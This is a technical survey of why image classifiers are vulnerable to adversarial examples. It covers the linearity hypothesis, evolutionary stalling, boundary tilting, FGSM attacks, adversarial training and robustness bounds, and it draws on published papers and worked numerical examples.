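# Linearity and Evolutionary Stalling as Explanations of Adversarial Examples

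## What adversarial examples are and how they were first explained

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the colour values of a photograph that a network labels correctly. The changes are too slight for a person to notice, but the network now puts the photograph in an unrelated class, often with high confidence. Researchers at Google, New York University and the University of Montreal described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and people have argued about its cause ever since. Two of the proposed causes are the kind of function that networks compute (the linearity hypothesis) and the way training treats examples that a network already gets right (evolutionary stalling).

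### A classifier that reads digits

Take a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the standard MNIST collection, so the network receives 784 numbers between 0 (blank) and 1 (full ink). It passes them through a few layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and puts out ten scores, one for each digit. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and the softmax function turns the ten logits $z_0, \dots, z_9$ into probabilities:

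$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image of a 3 gets a logit of 5 for the class "3", a logit of 3 for the class "8", and 0 for the other eight digits. Softmax then gives "3" a probability of 0.84 and "8" a probability of 0.11, and the other eight digits share the remaining 0.05.

Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For this image, the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. If the correct answer had been "8", the loss would have been 2.17. A training step calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

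We can also differentiate the loss with respect to the image's 784 pixel values, holding the weights fixed. The result is the input gradient. If its entry for some pixel is 0.4, adding 0.01 of ink at that pixel raises the loss by about 0.004. This is approximate because the gradient is the slope at the current image, and the slope may change as the image does. Still, an attacker who can compute the input gradient knows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss.

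Each possible image is also a point in a space of 784 dimensions, which the network divides into ten regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits tie. An image's margin is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary, so if the margin is small, a small change to the image can change the network's answer.

The margin differs from the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit (here 5 − 3 = 2). Multiplying all the weights and offsets in the last layer by 100 changes the logits to 500, 300 and 0. The gap grows to 200, and the network now assigns the class "3" a probability of almost 1. But any two logits that tied before still tie, so the boundary doesn't move and the margin stays the same.

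### What counts as a small change

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation in one of two ways. The maximum measure, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single input value. The Euclidean measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. Changing all 784 pixels of the digit by 0.1 has size 0.1 by the maximum measure and 2.8 by the Euclidean one, while turning a single blank pixel into full ink has size 1 by both. The margin also depends on which measure is used, so a network can look robust by one and fragile by the other.

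Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for preferring the maximum measure. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, in steps of 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes too small for the file format to record. In their MNIST experiments, however, they used values of ε up to 0.25, which is far larger than one step. They argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and people read the altered digits without difficulty. Adversarial changes are thus often not strictly imperceptible, but they must leave the correct answer the same.

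Neither measure tracks human perception closely. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016), the paper that proposed evolutionary stalling, pointed out that both are very sensitive to small geometric distortions that a person may not notice. For instance, shifting the digit sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values by a large amount. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, leaves the choice of measure open. It requires only that an adversarial example be similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, and that it change the model's prediction as the attacker wishes.

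### The discovery, and the idea of pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found their examples by posing a search problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, find the image $x'$ that the network assigns to $l$ and that lies as close to $x$ as possible in Euclidean distance. This is hard to solve directly, so they solved an easier problem, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives in this form:

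$$\text{minimise} \quad c\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \text{loss}_l(x'), \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

The second term is the loss computed as though $l$ were the correct answer. For the image of the 3, with "8" as the target, this loss starts at 2.17. If the search brings the logits for "3" and "8" together at 4 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the loss drops to 0.76 and the image sits on the decision boundary. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the search penalizes distance from the original image. If $c is too high, the search may never cross the boundary, and if it is too low, the search crosses but moves further than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore searched over $c$ as well, looking for the closest image that the network still misclassified.

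Until then, Rozsa and colleagues recall, researchers had generally expected deep networks to withstand moderate distortions, because the networks did so well on images they had not seen in training. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the search produced adversarial examples that people could not tell from the originals. Two other findings mattered more for the later argument over causes. Adversarial examples often transferred, meaning that an example made for one network also fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or trained on different images. The search also worked on softmax regression, a classifier with no hidden layers.

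Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as low-probability pockets in the space of inputs that an optimiser can find but random sampling around an image will rarely hit. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which can be found between any two real numbers even though a real number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. If adversarial examples were like that, they would almost never turn up in a test set, so a network could have high test accuracy even if nearly every test image had an adversarial example close by.

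The comparison describes where adversarial examples lie but doesn't explain why they are there. Szegedy and colleagues called the output of a deep network a highly nonlinear function of its input, but they did not name nonlinearity as the cause of adversarial examples. The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues reported speculation that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with too little averaging over models and too little regularisation (the use of penalties and similar methods to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely).

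Along a straight line through input space, a linear function changes at a constant rate, so two linear logits can swap order at most once. Logits that bend sharply can swap order and swap back within a short distance, and the stretch in between is a pocket. A network whose training images leave much of its behavior unconstrained might have such bends throughout input space.

This view has trouble explaining softmax regression, which has adversarial examples even though its logits are weighted sums of the pixels, with no bends to make a pocket. Nonlinearity is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples, though it could still contribute to them in deep networks. The bigger problem is that adversarial examples can transfer between networks. If the bends are accidents of one network's excess freedom, a second network trained separately should have them in other places. Goodfellow and colleagues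 asked why several such networks should mislabel the same adversarial inputs, and why they often agree on the wrong class when they do.

They also tested the suggestion about averaging by training twelve maxout networks (whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) on MNIST from different random seeds and pooling their predictions. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed against all twelve networks at ε = 0.25, and 87.9% of those designed against only one. If these errors came from quirks of individual networks, pooling should have removed most of them, but it removed almost none.

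### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Adversarial training is meant to fix the problem by training the network on adversarial examples. Each step attacks the current network, adds the resulting images to the training batch with their correct labels, and updates the weights. The attack has to run again at every step because the weights have changed and the previous step's images may no longer fool the network. Szegedy and colleagues had tried training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but their search for adversarial images was too slow for extensive use. Goodfellow and colleagues made the procedure practical with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes only one gradient and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

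Adversarial training helps but is far from a cure. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) selected four high-performing ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained against changes of up to ε = 4/255. Their accuracy on 1,000 unaltered photographs ranges from 71.0% to 79.7%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with the same ε, it ranges from 42.2% to 62.3%. Even the most robust of the four, a large transformer, loses 17 percentage points to the kind of changes it was trained to withstand.

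Making a network resistant to small changes also does not make its boundaries match a person's. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

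Gradient masking can make a network seem more robust than it is. It occurs when the network's gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial examples remain nearby. The digit classifier with its last layer multiplied by 100 is a simple case. With a logit gap of 200, single-precision arithmetic rounds both the loss on the image of the 3 and every entry of the input gradient to exactly zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow and fails. The scaling doesn't move the decision boundary, and an attack that uses the logits instead of the loss still gets a usable gradient.

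Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network on the output probabilities of another. Existing attacks failed to find adversarial examples for networks trained this way, until *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced attacks that succeeded and reported that the defence provided very little value. So when a new training method makes FGSM fail, the margins may have grown, or the gradients may only have become too small for the attack to use, and the success rate of FGSM alone cannot show which happened.

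### Three questions in one

"Why are there adversarial examples?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

- Given a trained network with its weights fixed, why does a misclassified point lie so close to almost every image that it gets right?
- Why does training produce such a network? Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent functions that resist small perturbations, so better settings of the weights exist in principle.
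- Why does the same altered image fool several networks?

The linearity hypothesis mainly addresses why trained networks are vulnerable to small perturbations and why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that a network's outputs respond almost linearly to changes in its input, so hundreds of tiny changes that push a logit in the same direction add up to a large change in it. They also argued that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights tends to align with another's. They explained less about training. Designers favour nearly linear components because these are easy to optimise, and the standard training objective does not include resistance to perturbations. That may explain why networks are close to linear, but not why training stops at a particular boundary.

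Evolutionary stalling is meant to address that gap. Rozsa and colleagues argued that once the network classifies a training image correctly, the image's loss falls and it contributes little to further weight updates. The boundary then stops moving away from the image, so a small perturbation can still push the image across it. This argument fits an earlier conclusion by Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio, who attributed adversarial examples more to the training procedure and its objective than to the network's architecture. Stalling makes it harder to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The same image might end up close to a boundary in two networks, but the argument doesn't imply that the two boundaries lie in the same direction from the image.

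Both explanations could be true of the same network, since a nearly linear network's training can also stall early. But they suggest different repairs. If linearity is the main cause, a less linear network should be harder to fool. If stalling is the main cause, making correctly classified images count for more in the weight updates should be enough, without changing the architecture.

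## How small changes add up in a linear classifier

The linearity hypothesis starts with classifiers that have no hidden layers, because there we can work out the effect of a perturbation exactly. Take a classifier that separates 3s from 7s. It multiplies each of the $n$ pixel values by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and answers "3" if the total is positive and "7" if it is negative:

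$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Adding a change $\eta$ to the image changes this score by $w \cdot \eta$, whatever the image was. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed ε in size, pixel $i$ can contribute at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$. To get that much from every pixel, the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the pixels with negative ones. The best choice is therefore $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the score rises by

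$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 = \varepsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. For a linear classifier, this is exactly what FGSM does, while for a deep network FGSM is only an approximation to the best attack. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed the factor $n$. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so it doesn't tighten as images get larger, but the total change in the score can keep growing.

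Suppose the image has 100 by 100 pixels, so $n$ = 10,000, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 0.01, each pixel can move the score by 0.0001, and if all the changes push the score in the same direction, together they move it by 1.0. If a coin toss decides the sign of each pixel's change instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01. The aligned change is 100 times larger, and in general the ratio is √n. If the image started with a score of 0.5, the aligned change would reverse the answer, while a random change would have to be 50 times its typical size to do the same.

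Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a Euclidean version of this for every linear classifier. They compared the average distance from an image to the decision boundary with the length of random perturbation that the classifier can withstand 99% of the time. The random perturbation is longer by a factor that grows as √n, where n is the number of pixels. For 2,500 pixels, their bounds put the factor between about 15 and 34. This explains why a classifier can withstand random noise but misclassify an image after a much smaller adversarial change. However, the result only bounds the ratio of the two lengths, so if the boundary is far away, the adversarial change is large too.

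### Sensor precision

The argument so far shows that a score can move a long way, but not that it shouldn't. To support the second claim, Goodfellow and colleagues relied on the argument they gave for the maximum measure, that changes too small for an 8-bit file to record should not matter. In the example above, changes of a single 8-bit step in every pixel still add up to 0.39. They compared the effect to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture, since the perturbation isn't noticeable in any single pixel but adds up in the weighted sum.

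This premise can fail because many pixels together can carry information that no single pixel does. If one class of photographs is brighter than the other by half a step on average, the difference is undetectable in any one pixel, but averaging over 10,000 noisy pixels can recover it, and a classifier is not wrong to use it. Goodfellow and colleagues excluded such cases by limiting the premise to problems with well-separated classes, but classes that look well separated to a person may not be well separated by a weighted sum of pixels.

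### Adversarial logistic regression

Logistic regression turns the score into the probability that the image is a 3, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Let the label $y$ be 1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7, so that $y\,s(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. The cross-entropy loss is $\zeta(-y\,s(x))$, where $\zeta(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$. This function is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large.

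The worst perturbation lowers $y\,s(x)$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so no search is necessary to train on adversarial examples. It is enough to minimise the average of

$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\,(w\cdot x + b)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues printed a formula in which the label also multiplies the term $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so the perturbation would help the classifier on one of the two classes. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) pointed out the mistake in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* and gave the version above.

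The formula resembles L1 weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$ to the loss. Both methods favour small weights. Weight decay pulls the weights down equally hard however well the classifier is doing, but adversarial training puts the penalty inside $\zeta$, so its effect shrinks as $y\,s(x)$ grows. If $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ = 1, an image with $y\,s(x)$ = 1 gives $\zeta$ a slope of 0.5, and the penalty pulls at half its full strength. For an image with $y\,s(x)$ = 5, the slope is only 0.018.

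Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that L1 weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do. The overestimate grows with more than two classes, because weight decay penalises the weights of every class as though one perturbation could exploit them all at once. In their tests on maxout networks, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

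Galloway and colleagues doubted that the penalty fades in practice. Early in training the scores are small, so every image falls where $\zeta$ is almost straight and the penalty acts at nearly full strength. The penalty shrinks the weights, which keeps the scores small and the penalty active. In their experiments on 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, this loop continued until only a few weights mattered. The resulting classifier was about 96% accurate on clean images and 71% under FGSM. However, an attacker could reduce its accuracy to chance by setting a few well-chosen pixels to full ink. Their experiment shows that the penalty need not fade when ε is large. At ε = 1/255 it would be more than sixty times weaker for the same weights, and the loop might never start.

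### Does a larger input make things worse?

The main evidence that linear classifiers are vulnerable came from the same task. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model that misclassified 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate to 99%. Tanay and Griffin (*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, 2016) accepted the result but rejected the explanation for three reasons.

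Tanay and Griffin began with the factor $n$. The score of the unaltered image is also a sum over $n$ pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as images get larger, this score also grows in proportion to $n$, and the change caused by the perturbation is no larger relative to it. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added a little noise to both the original and enlarged sets, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. An SVM looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test images took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, the typical change was 0.16 per pixel for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, almost the same even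 though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

Enlarging a picture is a special case of adding inputs, though, because the new pixels mostly repeat what their neighbours already show. The test proves that adding inputs doesn't always increase vulnerability, but it doesn't show what happens when the added inputs carry new information.

Their next objection was a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. They made images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. Moving an image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it further turns it into a genuine member of the other class. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but nobody would call the altered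 images adversarial. Goodfellow and colleagues had written in one place that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, and in another that linear behaviour in high dimensions is *sufficient* to cause them. The counterexample refutes only the second claim.

The last objection was that the perturbations look different. Those that fool deep networks on photographs are invisible and look like fine-grained noise. On 3s and 7s, the perturbations are easy to see, and Tanay and Griffin argued that they are also meaningful, because the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had found their perturbation hard to interpret. Galloway and colleagues later attributed this to the sign function, which changes pixels at the edge of the image, where the weights are almost zero, as much as pixels in the middle of the digit. If the two kinds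 of perturbation differ this much, the failures of linear classifiers on MNIST are weaker evidence about deep networks than they first seemed.

What remains of the dot-product argument is a comparison. Let $\bar x_+$ and $\bar x_-$ be the average images of the two classes, and suppose that the boundary passes halfway between them. The average image of a class then has a score of size $\tfrac12\,w\cdot(\bar x_+ - \bar x_-)$, and the attacker can remove $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ of it. The average image reaches the boundary when ε equals

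$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{w\cdot(\bar x_+ - \bar x_-)}{2\,\lVert w\rVert_1}$$

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both sums over $n$ inputs. For the black and white half-images, if each weight on the right is 1, the numerator is 5,000 and the denominator is 10,000, so ε* = 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the images had a million pixels.

Now suppose that the class averages differ by 1 in 100 pixels and not at all in the other 9,900. A classifier that gives weight only to the 100 useful pixels also has ε* = 0.5. If it gives weights of the same size to all 10,000 pixels, ε* drops to 0.005. With a million pixels, only 100 of them useful, it drops to 0.00005. So the number of inputs does matter if the classifier gives weight to inputs on which the class averages don't differ. Whether a trained classifier does this depends on the data and the training, so it can't be determined from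 $n$ alone.

### Boundary tilting

A classifier might give weight to such inputs for a good reason, such as using one pixel to help cancel the noise in another. Tanay and Griffin studied the case where the reason is bad. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well inside that part and still tilt so far that a small step out of it crosses the boundary.

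To measure the lean, they compared each classifier with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weights point along the line from one class average to the other. The deviation angle is the angle between these weights and the weights of the classifier in question. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derived a simple formula for what the angle costs. With equally many images in each class, the average Euclidean distance from an image to the boundary (counting misclassified images as negative) is

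$$d = \tfrac12\,\lVert \bar x_+ - \bar x_-\rVert_2\,\cos\theta$$

The distance is largest at θ = 0, where the two classifiers are parallel, and falls to zero as θ approaches 90 degrees. In the example with 100 useful pixels out of 10,000, giving every pixel equal weight produces an angle of 84 degrees and reduces the average distance from 5 to 0.5. The number of inputs affects the result only through θ and the distance between the averages.

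Tanay and Griffin also showed that a boundary can tilt with almost no loss of accuracy. If the images hardly vary in some direction, giving weight to that direction hardly changes the score of any real image. But an attacker can move an image as far as they like in that direction. In Tanay and Griffin's example with normally distributed data, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. If the class averages don't differ in that direction, the average distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of its original value.

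Tanay and Griffin attribute such a large tilt in the boundary to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the black and white half-images with pure noise, so that no classifier could label every image correctly by learning the real difference between the classes. An SVM that was allowed some training errors had a boundary 3 degrees from that of the nearest centroid classifier. When they forced the SVM to classify every training image correctly, it had to find a direction that happened to separate the noise images, and the angle rose to 87 degrees. The adversarial perturbations of this second classifier were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those of deep networks, although the classifier was still linear.

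They found the same pattern on 3s and 7s by varying the strength of regularisation. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest setting and about 83 degrees with the weakest, and the error on test images was lowest in between. Up to that point, accuracy improved as the angle grew, so a better classifier was also a more vulnerable one. Beyond it, the classifier became both more vulnerable and less accurate as the angle kept growing.

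The 2018 paper explains how regularisation controls the tilt. Scaling up the weights and the offset changes the loss without moving the boundary, as in the digit network whose last layer was multiplied by 100. When the weights are large, correctly classified images add almost nothing to the loss, so training adjusts the boundary to suit the few images that are still wrong. When a penalty keeps the weights small, every image contributes to the loss in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so minimising the loss pushes the boundary away from all of them. Evolutionary stalling is based on a similar idea, but here the classifier is linear and the size of the weights controls the effect.

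Galloway and colleagues then returned to Goodfellow and colleagues' task of telling 3s from 7s. They set the initial weights to the difference between the average digits and trained with L2 weight decay, which penalises the Euclidean length of the weight vector. At ε = 0.25, the FGSM error fell from 99% to 59%, while the error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%. They presented this as grounds for rejecting the linearity hypothesis. Tanay is an author of both this paper and the earlier critique, so it is not an independent check on the critique. A classifier with an error of 59% is also hardly robust, though they argued that little can be learned from a single value of ε. The comparison still supports the narrower conclusion that the difference in vulnerability comes from the weights learned in training, since both classifiers are equally linear and have the same 784 inputs.

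Tilting is a much less certain explanation for the failures of deep networks. Tanay and Griffin proposed it as a hypothesis, mainly because the perturbations look alike. Even for linear classifiers, regularisation helped only when they applied it to raw pixels. After a common preprocessing step that rescales each pixel by its variability, a well-regularised SVM had a test error of 1.2% but an angle of about 86 degrees. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, they reported that stronger weight decay increased the size of the perturbations needed to fool it and lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, but they said weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear. Transfer is also hard to explain by tilting, because a boundary that tilts to fit accidents of its training set should tilt differently for a different training set, unless the flat directions of the data are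 narrow enough to force similar tilts.

### Limits that apply to any training method

Regularisation can bring a linear classifier closer to the best available angle, but the distance between the class averages still limits what it can achieve. Fawzi and colleagues proved this without assuming anything about how the classifier was trained. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, that every image lies within distance $M$ of the origin, and that the classifier has no offset and an error rate of $R$. The average Euclidean distance to the boundary, ρ, then satisfies

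$$\rho \le \tfrac12\,\lVert \bar x_+ - \bar x_-\rVert_2 + 2MR$$

For a classifier that makes no errors, the limit is half the distance between the averages, the same value that Tanay and Griffin's formula gives at an angle of zero. The limit includes an error term because a classifier can always be made robust by letting it make errors. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same answer has no decision boundary, so no change to an image can alter its answer.

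Fawzi and colleagues illustrated the bound with square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They brightened every pixel of the vertical images by a small amount $a$ and darkened every pixel of the horizontal images by the same amount. A person sees the direction of the line, but a linear classifier can't use it, because each pixel is equally likely to be on the line in both classes, so the class averages differ only in brightness. Adding up all the pixels still gives perfect accuracy, but a change of $a$ in every pixel brings any image to the boundary. They set $a = 0.1/\sqrt n$, which keeps the Euclidean distance to the boundary at 0.1 for every image size. For 2,500 pixels, the change per pixel is 0.002, about half a step in an 8-bit file. The situation that Goodfellow and colleagues described does occur here, because the only difference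 a weighted sum can use is spread thinly over all the pixels.

A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can be more robust than a linear one. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, Fawzi and colleagues gave a quadratic formula that compares neighbouring pixels and detects the direction of the line regardless of brightness. The images lie 0.71 from its decision boundary, compared with 0.1 for the best linear classifier, and the smallest change that fools it visibly alters the line.

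They proved a bound for quadratic classifiers of the form $x^\top A x$ as well. It replaces the class averages with the matrices $C_+$ and $C_-$, whose entries are the average products of pairs of pixels in each class. With equally common classes and no errors,

$$\rho \le 2\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}\,\lVert C_+ - C_-\rVert_*}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and $K$ limits how lopsided the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of $A$ may be. Two classes can have almost the same average image and very different products, so this limit is often much higher. They concluded that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are not flexible enough for the task, which is nearly the opposite of Tanay and Griffin's diagnosis of overfitting. The two can be reconciled for linear classifiers: inflexibility sets the ceiling, and overfitting determines how far below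 it a classifier ends up.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the idea with SVMs of increasing flexibility, which had to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST and airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The most flexible SVM used a radial basis function (RBF), which scores an image by its distance from training images. They scaled every image to a Euclidean length of 1 and searched for the smallest change that would switch each SVM's classification.

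| Classifier | 4s and 5s: test error | 4s and 5s: average change needed | Airplanes and cars: test error | Airplanes and cars: average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF (narrow) | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, the more flexible classifiers were more accurate and harder to fool. Fooling the RBF classifier took a change almost half as large as the average distance from a digit to the nearest training image of the other class, which was 0.72. On the photographs, where the corresponding distance was 0.39, flexibility improved accuracy but barely affected robustness, and the quadratic classifier was slightly easier to fool than the linear one. The upper bound on the robustness of an error-free quadratic classifier for the photographs is 0.87 (with $K$ =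 1), about 29 times what the trained classifier achieved. The kind of inflexibility measured by the bound can't explain this gap. Fawzi and colleagues took it as a sign that a better training algorithm might make quadratic classifiers more robust.

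## From linear classifiers to deep networks

The dot-product argument carries over to a deep network only if the network's outputs change almost linearly with its input. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because of the units that networks are built from. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum, passes it on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. As long as a change to the image switches no ReLU on or off, each logit of a ReLU network is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it is linear until a different sum becomes the largest. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process sequences, carry information from one step to the next mainly by adding to it. A sigmoid unit's output follows an S-shaped curve, and designers tune sigmoid networks to keep most units on the steep, almost straight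 middle part because a unit on the flat part at either end passes back almost no gradient.

In each case, near-linearity makes training easier, so Goodfellow and colleagues saw a tension between making networks easy to train and making them resistant to perturbation. But their reasoning is about single units. An adversarial change may switch many ReLUs on or off at once, and many linear pieces can form a highly nonlinear function. Researchers therefore have to measure how close to linear a whole trained network is near its inputs.

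### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear, an attack designed for linear functions should work on it. Write $J(x)$ for the loss on image $x$, with the weights and the correct label fixed. Near $x$, the loss is approximately

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \eta\cdot\nabla_x J(x)$$

The attacker wants the $\eta$ that makes the last term as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than ε. This is the same problem as for the linear classifier, with the input gradient in place of the weights, so the answer has the same form:

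$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the input gradient in a single pass.

Suppose that, for the image of the 3 with a loss of 0.17, the entries of the input gradient have an average size of 0.01. At ε = 0.25, the predicted rise in loss is 0.25 × 784 × 0.01 = 1.96. This would bring the loss to 2.13 and lower the probability of "3" from 0.84 to 0.12. If the logits were exactly linear, the true rise would be at least this large, because the cross-entropy loss curves upwards as the logits change. In a deep network, the gradient may change direction as the image is perturbed, so the loss may rise by more or less than predicted.

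### Attacks on the networks of 2014

On an ImageNet photograph, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network, with ε = 0.007, about one step of an 8-bit file. On smaller images they measured error rates over whole test sets:

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
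| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two values of ε are on different scales because MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, while preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart. Such a model might be confident only about images that resemble real ones. The paper uses the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine because its own inference procedure classifies the digits and has a usable gradient. With many other generative models, the attack would have targeted a separate classifier on top. The Boltzmann machine misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Generative training alone is therefore not enough to protect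 a model, though another form of it might help.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM, which uses only one gradient, as evidence for linearity, but this inference is weak. FGSM works whenever the loss is high enough at the end of the step, so a loss that climbs steeply and then levels off can produce the same error rate as one that climbs in a straight line. The results therefore show that one gradient is enough to find errors, not that linearity causes them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues accepted in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that FGSM's success supports the hypothesis, but they thought local linearity could not be the full explanation. They pointed to adversarial examples at which the straight-line approximation fails and to less linear classifiers that were no more robust.

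More direct evidence came from following one test image, a 4, along its FGSM direction. As Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε, the maxout network's ten logits moved in visibly straight segments, and the network gave the same wrong answer over a wide range of ε. If that answer had come from a small pocket of inputs, it would have changed soon after it appeared. This result does bear on the shape of the function, but it comes from a single image and a single direction.

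Their experiments with random noise are harder to interpret. They trained one maxout network on images in which every pixel moved up or down by ε at random, and another on images with uniform noise between −ε and ε. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Both the linear view and the pocket view predict that training on noise would help little, the first because random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum, and the second because random noise would almost never land in a pocket.

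Adversarial training gave a clearer result, lowering the same kind of network's FGSM error to 17.9%. Gradient masking can't explain the whole drop, because examples made on the original network, which don't depend on the adversarially trained network's gradients, fooled that network only 19.6% of the time. If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, training on some of them should have done little to protect against the rest.

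The linear view also predicts that classifiers will give confident answers to meaningless images, since linear logits keep growing as the input moves away from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed their MNIST classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network's error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its errors. Softmax regression's error rate was 59.8%. Both rates are high, as predicted, but softmax regression has exactly linear logits and still had the lower rate. This suggests that something besides the degree of linearity matters, perhaps the size of the weights.

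### One linear classifier behind many networks

The ensemble of twelve maxout networks had shown that networks with different random seeds share most of their adversarial errors. The linear view attributes this to the broad range of directions that can fool a second network. A perturbation works if its dot product with that network's gradient is positive and large enough, even if it isn't the best attack on that network.

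This doesn't yet explain why the networks often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same training set. A linear classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, because it learns what the samples have in common. A perturbation aligned with those weights should then push every network towards the same class.

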